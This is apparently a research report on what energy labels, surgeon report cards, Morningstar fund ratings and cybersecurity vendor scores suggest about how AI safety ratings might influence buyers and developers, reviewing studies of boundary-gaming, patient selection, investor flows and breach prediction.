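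The state figures hardly changed the average efficiency of the air conditioners people bought, but buyers chose more efficient models in states where running them was expensive and less efficient models where it was cheap. This reduced the average lifetime cost of an air conditioner, including its purchase price, by about $10, and by $23 in the most expensive states. Better information about AI safety might similarly lead a hospital to pay more for a safer system and a greeting-card company to choose a cheaper, less safe one. That would suit both buyers but, as with heavier cars, could put outsiders at greater risk.

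Most participants could not say afterwards whether the figures they had seen were national or local. Davis and Metcalf conclude that people accept a label's figures without adjusting them to their own circumstances, which may be reasonable when the savings are small.

A simple mark can also discourage people from reading the details. Energy Star is an American government mark for efficient products, which appears alongside a compulsory label giving running costs. *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information* (Houde, 2014) used refrigerator sales records to identify different kinds of buyer. Some would pay far more for the mark than the electricity savings were worth, some responded to electricity costs but not to the mark, and others responded to neither. Houde estimated that imperfect information cost $12 to $17 per refrigerator sold.

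In *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information* (2018), Houde concludes that the Energy Star mark may help some buyers pay attention to energy use but lead others to ignore the more accurate figures. A certificate for AI models could have the same effects.

Researchers agree less about how well letter grades work on their own. Faure and colleagues cite a field experiment in Italy by d'Adda, Gao and Tavoni, in which people chose almost optimally using only the letter grades. Böning and colleagues cite a later version of that research as evidence that showing running costs as well has a positive effect. Both findings could be true if the letters already gave buyers most of the information they needed.

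### Why producers stop just past a boundary

Andor and colleagues also found that most participants valued a better grade more than the electricity it saved. This gives manufacturers a reason to design appliances that just qualify for the better grade.

A hypothetical refrigerator with a reference use of 200 kilowatt-hours a year and an actual use of 202 has an index of 101 and gets an F. Cutting its use to 198 would raise the grade to E and save the buyer about €18 over 15 years, at €0.30 per kilowatt-hour. In Germany, buyers would pay about €43 more for an E than for an F, according to Doganoglu and colleagues. Cutting its use further, to 162, would save the buyer another €162, but the index would be 81, which is still an E. If buyers looked only at the letter, the manufacturer would earn nothing extra for this larger improvement.

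Homeowners also respond to the boundaries between label classes. Comerford, Moro and colleagues (2021) report in *Leveraging the motivational effects of labels* that people who need an energy label to sell their home become motivated to renovate if doing so would move the home into a higher class. Chilean cereal makers and carmakers likewise aimed for the limits that earned them a better label.

### Fixed grades or periodic resets

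Like crash-test raters, the EU faced a choice between keeping a fixed scale, on which more and more products earn the top grades, and resetting it, which changes what a grade means. It first tried a third option, adding grades above the old top, which kept existing grades valid but made the worst products look good. When it reset the scale in 2021, it also changed how it calculates the efficiency index, so an old grade doesn't convert directly into a new one.

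The EU tried to delay the next round of bunching by leaving the A grade empty at first and B and C nearly empty. It expects to reset the scale roughly every 10 years, which may be often enough for refrigerators. The average electricity use of new cooling appliances in the EU fell by 12.4% between 2010 and 2014, and at that rate refrigerators would take about 34 years to improve from the edge of G to the edge of A. If an AI model's failure rate halved every year, it would fall by the same proportion in about 19 months.

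A rater of AI models would therefore have to reset its grades often, and each reset would risk the confusion that Faure and colleagues found when people saw two labels at once. The rater could reduce this confusion by putting the year on every grade and withdrawing the old grades the day the new ones appear. Publishing the failure rate behind each grade would also help, as long as the test stayed the same.

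AI tests can't stay the same for long, because attackers find new methods and developers may train their models on old tests. To keep the results comparable, the rater would have to run each new test on older models, and it could do this only for models that were still available.

Buyers who require a minimum rating need the most warning of a reset. If a company's contracts require "at least a B", all of its suppliers could fail to qualify the day after a reset, even though their systems are as safe as before. Specifying the test version and the maximum failure rate in the contract would be better.

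## Patient choice after surgeons and hospitals were graded

People who need heart surgery have far more at stake than people buying refrigerators, and they get all the benefit of choosing well. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary artery bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery. Researchers have used these report cards to study whether patients moved to better surgeons and whether the surgeons improved.

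### How the report cards adjust for risk

According to McLean, New York was already collecting the data when the newspaper *Newsday* sued to make the state disclose individual providers' results. The state released death rates for each hospital in December 1990 and for each surgeon from 1992. Pennsylvania published both in November 1992.

Raw death rates make surgeons who accept the sickest patients look bad. Risk adjustment corrects for this by comparing a surgeon's actual deaths with the number expected given the patients' health. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, explain that New York records about 40 conditions, such as diabetes and kidney failure, and uses a statistical model to predict each patient's chance of dying in hospital. The adjusted rate is then

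adjusted death rate = (actual deaths / expected deaths) × statewide death rate.

In an invented example, the model predicts a 1% chance of death for low-risk patients and a 6% chance for high-risk patients. The statewide death rate is 2.5%, and two surgeons each operate on 200 people.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk patients | 80 | 176 |
| High-risk patients | 120 | 24 |
| Actual deaths | 6 | 4 |
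| Raw death rate | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Expected deaths | 8.0 | 3.2 |
| Adjusted death rate | 1.9% | 3.1% |

Surgeon B has the lower raw death rate, but surgeon A did better than expected and B did worse.

Risk adjustment can't remove the effect of luck. A surgeon whose patients each have a 2.5% chance of dying will lose five out of 200 on average, but has about a 13% chance of losing eight or more and looking much worse than average. New York therefore labels hospitals as good or bad only when their difference from the state average is statistically significant. The results also take years to appear. The state released its 1999 data in September 2002.

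### Whether patients used the ratings

*Use of Public Performance Reports* (Schneider and Epstein, 1998) describes a 1996 telephone survey of heart-surgery patients in Pennsylvania. Only 12% knew about the report card before their operation, and fewer than 1% said ratings had a moderate or major effect on their choice. One reason may be that patients rely on the doctor who refers them, as *How many patients really use quality report cards* points out.

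In an earlier survey of heart specialists, Schneider and Epstein found that Pennsylvania's report card had limited credibility and little influence on referrals. Patients were therefore unlikely to benefit much from their cardiologists using the ratings for them.

Hospital records show slightly more movement. Cutler and colleagues tracked bypass operations at each New York hospital from 1991 to 1999. In the year after the state first identified a hospital as having high mortality, it performed 4.9 fewer operations a month, a fall of about 10% for an average hospital. Estimates for later years also suggest a fall but are not statistically significant. Hospitals identified as unusually good had no statistically significant gain, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large one.

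The whole decline was among healthier patients, whose operations at the high-mortality hospitals fell by about 15%. The number of sicker patients did not change. Cutler and colleagues think this suggests that patients or their cardiologists were avoiding these hospitals, since sicker patients often need surgery sooner and have less time to compare hospitals. Surgeons at these hospitals may also have decided to operate less. The data don't show whether the missing patients had surgery elsewhere or not at all.

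*The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) reports no effect of the ratings on market share, even though they were free and useful. Patients who used the latest report to pick a top performer were about half as likely to die as those who picked from the bottom quarter. MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share* gives adjusted death rates of 1.58% for the best tenth of surgeons and 3.20% for the worst tenth, a difference of about 16 deaths per 1,000 operations.

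The two results are compatible, because a temporary fall at the few hospitals the state singled out could easily be missed in a comparison of all 31 hospitals. Mukamel and Mushlin, whom Cutler and colleagues cite, found that hospitals and surgeons with better results gained market share, and a later analysis that allowed for distance also found an effect on the choice of surgeon. Some patients probably moved, but far fewer than the difference in death rates would justify.

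### What changed at the worst hospitals

Cutler and colleagues found a larger change in the quality of care. In the year after the state identified a hospital as high-mortality, its adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 3.82%. The rate stayed lower for three years.

A rough calculation compares this with the effect of patients moving. Suppose a high-mortality hospital performs 600 bypasses a year and loses 60 of those patients to hospitals with the average death rate of 2.55%. Their move would prevent about 0.8 deaths a year, and probably fewer, since healthier patients are more likely to leave. If the death rate among the 540 who stay fell by 1.2 percentage points, that would prevent about 6.5 deaths a year.

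Some of that improvement would have happened anyway, because a hospital is most likely to be identified as bad after a run of bad luck, which usually ends. Chassin, a former health commissioner of New York, says the published data prompted many hospitals to improve their heart surgery and substantially reduced deaths across the state. But Cutler and colleagues cite research by Ghali and others in which New York's fall in deaths between 1990 and 1992 was not significantly different from that in Massachusetts, which had no report cards.

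Average quality can also rise because poor surgeons leave. According to MDedge, 20% of surgeons in the bottom quarter stopped performing bypasses in New York after a report came out, compared with 5% of the rest. Jha and Epstein traced 25 of the surgeons who left and found nine still performing bypasses in other states, where New York's report cards would not have protected their patients. Of the 18 who answered questions about why they left, 10 said the report card had not influenced them. In the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients may be making fatal mistake ignoring bypass ratings*, Epstein cautions that such departures are welcome only if the ratings correctly identify poor surgeons.

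### Turning away sicker patients

A surgeon can also get a better rating by avoiding patients who are likely to die. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives three reasons why risk adjustment may not prevent this. Surgeons can see risks that the adjustment leaves out, such as how severe a patient's diabetes is. Weak surgeons do nearly as well as good ones on healthy patients, so treating mostly healthy patients hides their lack of skill. And a few unexpected deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a run of good luck would help it much less.

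In Schneider and Epstein's earlier survey, 63% of heart surgeons said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

Dranove and colleagues tested the claim with records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in treatment in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They measured each patient's earlier health by the cost of any hospital care in the previous year.

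One study looked at everyone admitted with a heart attack as well as everyone who had a bypass. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on, so the heart attack group, which they don't select, should reveal any harm to people they turned away.

Between 1990 and 1994, bypass patients' hospital costs in the year before surgery fell by 7% in New York and Pennsylvania, the two states with report cards, and hardly changed elsewhere. Heart-attack patients' previous-year costs rose by similar amounts in both groups of states, 8.5% and 9.4%. Surgeons in the report-card states had therefore shifted towards healthier patients, even though the people having heart attacks were no healthier.

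The table shows the estimated effect of the report cards on heart-attack patients over the following year. "Sicker" patients are those who had also been in hospital during the year before. In angioplasty, an alternative to bypass surgery, a doctor widens the artery from inside.

| Outcome within a year | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Had a bypass | +0.81 points | +0.16 points |
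| Had an angioplasty | −1.73 points | −1.50 points |
| Returned to hospital with heart failure | −0.20 points | +2.07 points |
| Returned to hospital with another heart attack | −0.15 points | +0.40 points |
| Died | +0.37 points | +0.35 points |
| Hospital spending | about +3% | about +6% |

The clearest harm was the rise in heart failure among sicker patients, which was large compared with an average rate of 9.4%. The changes in deaths are not statistically significant in this version. When Dranove and colleagues assumed that New York's report cards took effect in 1993, once they covered individual surgeons, deaths among sicker patients rose by a statistically significant 0.82 points. Sicker patients cost more to treat even though they had fewer procedures, probably because worse treatment led to more complications.

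One benefit of the report cards was that sicker heart-attack patients became more concentrated in teaching hospitals, which may be better at treating difficult cases. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that, in the short run, the report cards raised costs and made patients worse off overall.

Among people who had bypasses, the group most earlier research had studied, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Grading therefore looks like a success if researchers count only these patients, but a failure if they count everyone who might have needed a bypass.

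### Objections to the selection finding

The result depends on the assumption that New York and Pennsylvania would otherwise have followed the same trends as other states. When Dranove and colleagues used only three neighbouring states for comparison, the rise in spending was no longer significant, but the shift towards healthier bypass patients and the harm to sicker ones remained. The previous year's hospital costs are also a crude measure of health, since someone with a serious illness may not have been in hospital that year.

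Cutler and colleagues found that high-mortality hospitals in New York kept operating on as many high-risk patients as before. This counts against the idea that a bad rating makes a hospital avoid difficult cases. But New York graded every hospital, so if surgeons throughout the state had become more cautious, a comparison between its hospitals might not show it. Cutler and colleagues also cite a study by Omoigui and others, which found that more high-risk patients left New York for surgery after the report cards began.

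Even if the harm was real, it may have been temporary. Dranove and colleagues had at most four years of data after the report cards appeared, and they say long-run gains from better surgery could outweigh the early damage.

The design of a report card could also matter. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness instead of by operation. Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that doctors there shifted bypasses towards healthier patients, and readmissions for heart failure fell by 0.6 percentage points. Zhang (2011) argues in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?* that a surgeon has a reason to pass a difficult case to a more skilled colleague if the state grades only the hospital, but that the colleague has a reason to refuse if the state grades each surgeon.

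### Professional pride

Surgeons might improve after a bad rating because they expect to lose patients or because they are unhappy to learn that their peers do better. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, used Pennsylvania's report cards to separate these motives. If surgeons cared only about profit, they would respond to information about quality only because it affected demand. Kolstad therefore looked for a response to information that was new to surgeons and unrelated to patients' choices.

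Suppose two surgeons would each lose the same number of patients if their results stayed poor. One already suspected that she was below average, but the other thought he was above average until he saw his grade. They have the same financial reason to improve, so if he improves more, the difference is probably a response to the news. Similarly, if two surgeons receive the same news but one's patients can more easily go elsewhere, any extra improvement by that surgeon is probably a response to the risk of losing patients.

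Kolstad found that surgeons responded four times as strongly to new information about their performance as to profit. According to Knowledge at Wharton, he thinks that publishing quality reports to change consumers' behaviour may be a wasted effort, and that doctors may be the more important audience.

Few patients used the ratings, so surgeons had little profit at stake, and their small response to it doesn't show that they are indifferent to losing patients. Pride may also depend on other people seeing the results. A surgeon might ignore a private comparison but work hard to avoid embarrassment in front of colleagues. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) concludes from Dranove and colleagues' work and a study by Chen and Meinecke that only public report cards improve quality and affect which patients surgeons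 accept.

Surgeons also belong to a profession with strong norms, and each is personally responsible for their own score. Kolstad's result may therefore apply less well to large companies such as AI developers, whose ratings reflect the work of hundreds of people.

### Telling better surgery from easier cases

The death rate among surgery patients can fall by the same amount whether surgeons get better or avoid sicker patients. Suppose 250 people have heart disease. For 150 of them, the chance of dying is 1% with or without surgery. For the other 100, it is 6% with surgery and 12% without. The state's records don't distinguish the two groups, so risk adjustment makes no difference. At first, surgeons operate on 100 of the healthier people and all 100 of the sicker ones.

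In one scenario, the surgeons improve and reduce the sicker patients' risk from 6% to 3.5%. In the other, their skill stays the same, but they turn away 50 sicker patients and operate on 50 healthier ones instead.

| | At first | Better surgery | Easier cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate among people who have surgery | 3.5% | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| Death rate among everyone with heart disease | 3.0% | 2.0% | 4.2% |

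A rater who saw only the operations would give both groups of surgeons the same score. The rater has to follow everyone with the disease to tell them apart, including people who never had surgery or who went to another state for it. Dranove and colleagues recommend research on such report cards, which grade the care of an illness instead of the results of an operation. More detailed records of patients' health would also help, but only if they captured whatever surgeons were using to choose patients.

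The same problem would affect a rating based on accidents that AI systems cause in real use, because a developer could reduce its accident rate by declining risky customers or difficult tasks. Tests that give every model the same prompts avoid this if they count refusals. A rater using accident records would need to know which tasks each system refused and what happened when customers took those tasks elsewhere.

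## Investor money and Morningstar ratings

Few heart patients used report cards that could have sharply reduced their risk of dying, but investors move billions of dollars in response to ratings of mutual funds, which pool many people's money to buy shares or bonds. The best-known ratings come from Morningstar, an investment research company that introduced its five-star system in 1985. They are a poor guide to which fund will do best.

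### How a fund earns its stars

Morningstar rates a fund by comparing its past returns with those of other funds in the same category, such as funds that buy shares in small American companies. It adjusts the returns for risk and subtracts sales charges. Morningstar gives five stars to the top 10% of funds in each category, four to the next 22.5%, three to the middle 35%, two to the next 22.5% and one to the bottom 10% (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2015, *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?*). Funds less than three years old get no rating.

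Morningstar first rates a fund on its last three years. Once the fund is five years old, Morningstar also rates its five-year record and gives that rating 60% of the weight. Suppose a fund is at the 89th percentile over three years, which earns four stars, and at the 90th over five years, which earns five. Its average is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.6, which rounds up to five stars. A fund with those percentiles reversed averages 4.4 and gets four stars, even though its record is almost identical.

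Because Morningstar fixes the share of funds in each grade, the stars can't bunch at the top as crash ratings did. But if every fund in a category lost money, a tenth of them would still get five stars. An AI safety rating with fixed shares would always give buyers a clear top group, but its models might still be unsafe.

### Separating the star from the performance

A fund that gains a star has usually performed well, so new investors might be responding to its performance rather than the star. In *Star Power*, Del Guercio and Tkac (2008) separated the two effects using more than 10,000 rating changes. They estimated how much money each fund would have attracted if it had kept its old rating, then compared this with what it actually attracted. They called the difference abnormal flow.

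Huang, Li and Weng (2020) found in *Star Ratings and the Incentives of Mutual Funds* that upgrades from four stars to five brought abnormal flows of 53% to 61%. Downgrades drove money away, some of it within the same month. Funds whose percentile rank rose while their stars stayed the same had no significant abnormal flow, so investors seem to have responded to the star itself.

In an earlier draft, Del Guercio and Tkac (2001) also studied funds that had just turned three years old and received their first rating. Those that began with five stars attracted an average of $26 million more than expected over six months, or 53% above normal. This implies about $75 million instead of $49 million. A first rating of three or four stars had little or no effect, according to Financial Planning's *Oh, Those Stars in Your Eyes*.

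Don Phillips, a managing director at Morningstar, told Financial Planning that the link between star ratings and investor money was more correlation than causation. In his view, the stars reflect what investors already look for, such as good long-term performance.

Reuter and Zitzewitz compared funds just above a star threshold with funds just below it, whose records were nearly the same. Over the next six months, the funds just above received extra money worth about 2.5% of their assets. If investors cared only about long-term performance, the two groups should have received about the same amount.

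### Whether investors look for skill

Economists often measure a fund manager's skill by alpha, because a fund can earn a high return by taking more risk. Alpha is the return left over after subtracting what an investor would expect from the fund's exposure to the market. Suppose shares in general beat safe investments by 10% in a year. A fund that swings 1.2 times as much as the market should beat safe investments by 12%, so if it beats them by 13%, its alpha is 1%. A fund that swings 0.8 times as much as the market should beat them by 8%, so if it beats them by 10%, its alpha is 2%, which is higher than the first fund's even though its return is lower.

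*What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?* (Ben-David, Li and colleagues, 2022) concludes that investors rely on simple signals and probably don't try to work out managers' alpha. In a 2019 draft, Ben-David and colleagues calculated that five-star funds took in a net $656 billion between 1997 and 2011. Equally large groups of funds with the highest raw returns, or the highest alpha by each of three measures, took in only $274 billion to $326 billion each.

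The table gives the draft's averages for American share funds. The return is a weighted average over the previous 18 months, and the flow is the net money investors added or withdrew, as a percentage of the fund's assets.

| Rating | Past monthly return | Monthly flow |
|---|---|---|
| One star | −0.08% | −1.54% |
| Two stars | 0.18% | −1.23% |
| Three stars | 0.36% | −0.69% |
| Four stars | 0.55% | +0.17% |
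| Five stars | 0.78% | +1.14% |

At these rates, a five-star fund would grow by about 15% in a year from new money alone, and a one-star fund would shrink by about 17%. The stars don't explain all of this difference, because investors also chase past returns directly.

Two well-known studies from 2016 had concluded that investors are more sophisticated, because they discount returns that come from market exposure. Ben-David and colleagues checked one of the studies' tests by simulating investors who followed only raw returns and star ratings. The test gave almost the same result for simulated and real investors, so it can't show that real investors adjust for risk.

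Ben-David and colleagues found that money followed Morningstar's stars equally strongly before and after the company changed its rating method in June 2002. Until then, Morningstar had ranked all American share funds together, so when small companies' shares did well, many of the funds that owned them gained stars. It then began ranking funds against others with a similar style, and more than half of them changed rating in a single month. The new method removed much of the effect of a fashionable style, so investors who wanted to find skilled managers should have trusted the new stars more.

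Huang and colleagues offer a theory in which following star ratings is rational. Investors in their model can't see whether a fund has done the research it needs to beat its rivals. Among funds with the same rating, those with slightly better records have less incentive to do new research, so investors expect the same performance from all of them. This explains why a fund that rises in rank without gaining a star attracts no extra money. The theory is harder to reconcile with the 2002 change in the ratings, because the old and new ratings sorted funds very differently and investors followed both.

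### How well the stars predict returns

Low Morningstar ratings have predicted funds' later performance better than high ones. In a 2000 study of more than 600 funds, Christopher Blake and Matthew Morey found that funds with low ratings went on to do poorly, but they found little evidence that five-star funds did better than those with three or four stars. Fordham Now, their university's news service, quotes Blake as saying the stars are useful for identifying funds to avoid.

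The stars may have become more useful after 2002. LeCompte, who writes for the investment research site CXO Advisory, summarises a study by Morey and Aron Gottesman of 1,902 funds that had ratings in June 2002. Over the next three years, each additional star was associated with better performance. But the study covered only one three-year period, and an investing style that happened to do well then could have influenced the result.

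In its own defence of the stars, Morningstar found that from 2003 to 2015 four- and five-star funds consistently did better than three-star funds, and one- and two-star funds did worse. CXO Advisory reports that highly rated funds also tended to charge lower fees, which probably explains why the difference lasted. If two funds both earn 6% a year before fees, but one charges 0.5% and the other 1.5%, $10,000 in the cheaper one will be worth about $1,550 more after 10 years. An investor could get this benefit by comparing fees, without looking at the stars.

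Past performance is a weak guide to future performance because so much of it is luck. Reuter and Zitzewitz estimate that a fund that beats its peers by one percentage point this year will beat them by only about 0.09 points next year. The rating also doesn't account for a change of manager, as Kiplinger's *What Do Morningstar's Stars Really Tell Us?* points out, so a fund can keep stars earned by its previous manager.

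In 2004, the economists Jonathan Berk and Richard Green proposed a more charitable explanation. Investors may correctly identify skilled managers and give them so much money that they run out of good investments. Five-star funds would then do no better than others because investors had used the information well. Reuter and Zitzewitz tested this using the extra money that funds receive when they narrowly gain a star. They found little evidence that this money reduced later returns, so fund growth is unlikely to explain much of five-star funds' ordinary performance.

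In 2011, Morningstar introduced a separate rating based on analysts' judgment of a fund's prospects, including its managers and investment process. Cheng, Lu and Zhang (2021), in *What Should Investors Care About?*, found that this rating identified funds that went on to do better, mostly because of which funds the analysts chose to cover, but that ordinary investors did not follow it. A Morningstar study described in Institutional Investor's *Funds Ebb and Flow at the Hands of Morningstar Analysts* found that money did follow the analysts' ratings, though less strongly than it followed the stars. Under either finding, the analyst rating influences investors less than the star rating does, even though it is a better guide to future performance.

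Buyers of AI models could make the same mistake, so a rise in sales of a highly rated model would not show that safety scores predict how models behave in use.

### Globes for sustainability

In March 2016, Morningstar also began giving funds one to five globes for sustainability. The rating reflects how well the companies in a fund handle environmental, social and governance issues. Morningstar gives out globes in the same fixed percentages as stars. Anyone could already look up a fund's holdings and the scores for those companies, but combining them took considerable effort. The launch therefore made existing information easy to see without changing the funds.

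Hartzmark and Sussman (2019), in *Do Investors Value Sustainability?*, used this as a natural experiment. In the nine months before the launch, money flowed at similar rates into funds that would later get one globe and funds that would get five. The table shows the flows over the next 11 months.

| | One globe | Two to four globes | Five globes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in fund size from investors' money | about −6% | no significant effect | about +4% |
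| Money moved by the rating | $12–15 billion out | – | $24–32 billion in |
| Average monthly return above safe investments | 1.90% | 1.59% | 1.34% |

The inflow was larger in dollars because five-globe funds already held more money. Unlike shoppers who saw Nutri-Score labels, investors turned away from the worst-rated products.

Investors largely ignored differences between funds with the same number of globes. Morningstar printed each fund's exact percentile in smaller type beside the globes, but a fund just inside the top 10% attracted noticeably more money than one just outside it. The main exception was the worst 3% of funds, from which investors withdrew more money than from other one-globe funds. An AI developer might similarly gain nothing by moving from one middle grade to the next.

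Investors did not earn more by choosing funds with more globes. One-globe funds had higher returns than five-globe funds in every comparison that Hartzmark and Sussman made, but some of the differences were not statistically significant, and 11 months is too short a period to be conclusive.

The researchers showed hypothetical funds to 269 business students and 576 people online to find out why people wanted the five-globe funds. Both groups expected funds with more globes to earn higher returns at lower risk. Participants who considered environmental or social issues also put more money in five-globe funds than these expectations could explain. The demand therefore seems to have come partly from concern for others and partly from a belief that responsible companies make better investments. AI customers may likewise assume that a model with a good safety rating is more accurate, which could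 make them willing to pay for safeguards that mostly protect other people.

These results may overstate the lasting effect of the globes. Morningstar promoted the launch heavily, and Hartzmark and Sussman expect the flows to weaken once investors have moved to the funds they prefer. Morningstar also supplied the data, and Sussman sat on one of its advisory boards. The rated funds held more than $8 trillion, so even $32 billion was 0.4% of the total.

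### Which of these conditions hold for AI

Morningstar's stars and globes are easy to use because each reduces a complicated calculation to one symbol. Some AI safety ratings also give a single grade, but none is as dominant as the stars. A customer who finds two ratings that disagree may ignore both.

Investors also see Morningstar's ratings while they are choosing a fund. The globes appear on each fund's Morningstar page, and some clients can use them to filter a search. Customers mostly don't see AI safety ratings while they are choosing a model, though a service that sells many developers' models could put a grade next to each model's price.

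Many investors learn about Morningstar's star ratings through other people. In December 2017, Morningstar's subscribers included 255,000 financial advisers as well as 11.9 million individual investors, and fund companies routinely put good ratings in their advertisements. An AI developer could advertise a good safety rating too, but a C+ would do little to attract customers. Companies' security staff could play a role similar to that of financial advisers if they used safety ratings when recommending models.

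Finally, investors can choose from thousands of funds, many of them close substitutes, and can often switch just by sending their next payment to a different one. Individual chatbot users can switch almost as easily, but a company that has built software around one model has to test a replacement first. AI customers also have far fewer rated options, since the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies. Morningstar gives its top grade to a tenth of funds, and a tenth of nine companies is less than one.

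## Security and safety ratings in business procurement

At a large company, purchasing staff, lawyers and the security team usually review a new supplier, so a rating can affect what every employee uses even if only the security team sees it. Companies have used cybersecurity ratings to judge suppliers since the 2010s, which makes them the closest business precedent for AI safety ratings.

### Scoring a company's security from outside

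BitSight and SecurityScorecard, two of the best-known rating firms, score companies without access to their internal systems. They look for weaknesses that anyone can detect over the internet, such as out-of-date software, open connections that an attacker could use, and missing protection against forged emails. They also look for signs of an existing problem, such as spam coming from a company's computers. According to JD Supra, rating firms also search hackers' forums, and typically do all this without the company's knowledge. SecurityScorecard collects more than 200 types of measurement on over 12 million organisations (SecurityScorecard, 2024).

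A rating firm works out which internet addresses belong to a company, checks them for weaknesses and combines the results into a score. BitSight's scale runs from 250 to 900, while SecurityScorecard gives letter grades from A to F. The firms keep their exact formulas secret, so a supplier may not know how much a repair would improve its score. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) describes software that predicts the improvement from past scores. Low scores were harder to predict, and the companies that have them need the most help.

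Suppose a hospital wants to buy payroll software and requires a security grade of at least B. A bidder with an A answers a short questionnaire, while one with a B also has to provide an auditor's report. A bidder with a C gets a list of its weaknesses, and the hospital drops it if it doesn't fix them within a month. After signing, the hospital monitors the supplier's grade and asks for an explanation if it falls. SecurityScorecard recommends using grades to set minimum standards for new suppliers and to decide how closely to examine each one. Connect Europe, the European telecom operators' lobby group, complains in *Cyber Security Rating* (2025) that some buyers also write scores into contracts.

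The benefit to the hospital depends on how well the scores predict breaches. In an invented example, 20 of its 100 suppliers have low scores and a 5% chance each of a breach in the next year, while the other 80 have a 1% chance each. The hospital should then expect 1.8 breaches (20 × 0.05 + 80 × 0.01). Replacing the 20 with higher-scoring suppliers would reduce this to 1.0, but about 19 of the 20 that lost the business would not have had a breach that year.

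### Whether the scores predict breaches

The most impressive figures come from studies by SecurityScorecard and BitSight, which sell the ratings they were testing. SecurityScorecard says companies with an F are 13.8 times as likely to have a data breach as those with an A. BitSight's *From the Server Room to the Board Room* compared the ratings of 27,458 companies with records of 2,671 breaches. Companies rated 400 or below were more than five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or above.

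BitSight (2022) announced that the insurance broker Marsh McLennan had found correlations between security incidents and 14 BitSight measures, including the overall rating. Intelligent Insurer's *New Marsh study finds link between cybersecurity incidents and ratings* (2022) reports that Marsh McLennan chose the method itself.

Ratios like these can exaggerate what a buyer learns from a score, because breaches are more common in large organisations and in healthcare, and a buyer already knows a supplier's size and industry. In *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*, Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022) measured how much the scores add to that knowledge, using data on 38,345 companies in healthcare, oil and gas, and retail. Given one company that had a breach and one that did not, a model using only size and industry ranked the breached company as riskier 76.5% of the time. Adding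 BitSight's scores raised this to 77.8%. BitSight supplied the data and gave feedback on the project.

The scores may be more useful to a buyer than this small gain suggests. Rival payroll companies are all in the same industry and often similar in size, so a buyer can't learn much by comparing them on those facts.

*The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches* (Choi and Johnson, 2021) compared American hospitals with themselves in different years, so lasting differences between hospitals, such as size, could not explain the results. BitSight supplied the ratings for this study too, and each extra point was associated with 0.6% lower odds of a breach, or about 26% lower odds for 50 points (0.994^50 ≈ 0.74).

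Choi and Johnson's estimates of the risk itself are much less reliable. For a hospital rated 400, they predicted a 38% chance of a breach within a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5% to 74%. Their abstract gives a range of 14% to 33% for low-rated hospitals, while the main text gives 38% to 49%. Both ranges are far too high for hospitals in general, because they deliberately chose a sample in which 257 of 588 hospitals had had a breach. Of the roughly 4,800 hospitals they started from, about 1% had a breach in an average year.

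There is little evidence on whether rival rating firms give the same company similar scores. Connect Europe says the scores are not comparable because each firm may count a different set of internet addresses, but it gives no figures, and its members have an interest in discrediting the scores. A researcher could settle the question by comparing two firms' scores for the same thousand companies.

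### Suppliers' complaints and the 2017 principles

Telecom operators have particular reason to complain, because a rating firm may treat every internet address registered to an operator as part of the operator's own network, even though customers use most of them. For example, an operator might use 5,000 addresses itself, of which 5 show signs of infection, while its customers use another 95,000, of which 1,900 do. The operator's own infection rate would be 0.1%, but the firm would calculate 1.9%.

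USTelecom, the American operators' association, describes this in *Enhancing Cybersecurity Scoring Methodologies* as a flaw that people have known about since 2018 and that also affects cloud providers. BitSight and SecurityScorecard removed telecom companies' industry scores from their public websites after discussions with the industry, according to USTelecom's *Quantitative Cybersecurity Ratings* (2024). Connect Europe also objects that some raters treat largely theoretical weaknesses in encryption as seriously as flaws that let an attacker run programs on a company's computers.

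In 2017, large companies helped establish principles for firms that rate cybersecurity. The companies used these ratings to judge their partners, but they were also rated themselves and wanted to be able to challenge the results, as Reuters' *US banks, corporations establish principles for cyber risk ratings firms* (2017) explains. Under the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* (2017), rating firms should show each company its rating and the data behind any changes, mark disputed ratings and correct errors promptly. They should also provide evidence that their methods work and give notice before changing them. Paying a rating firm should not directly affect a company's score. About 40 organisations supported the principles, including BitSight and SecurityScorecard.

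The principles are voluntary, and in 2025 Connect Europe was still asking for a right to dispute ratings. The research company Forrester (2024) is more positive, saying that some rating firms have taken complaints seriously and given rated companies more control over their data.

The principle that rating firms should not publicise an individual organisation's score conflicts with how most AI safety ratings work. A low score seen only by the rated company and paying subscribers causes less public embarrassment than an F in a published index. Unpublished scores are also harder for independent researchers to study, which may be why the academic studies relied on data from BitSight.

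### Whether a score changes who wins a contract

There is almost no direct evidence that a better score helps a supplier win a contract. No published study seems to have compared bidders with similar products and prices but different scores. The available surveys, several from companies that sell security products, don't measure this effect specifically.

Many companies have access to the scores. Forrester's *Announcing The Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Platforms Landscape, Q4 2025* (2025), which promotes a report Forrester sells to clients, says that 78% of enterprise risk professionals have adopted a ratings platform. It describes purchasing staff and insurers using the scores as a "due diligence stick". But a company can subscribe to a platform without ever rejecting a supplier because of its score.

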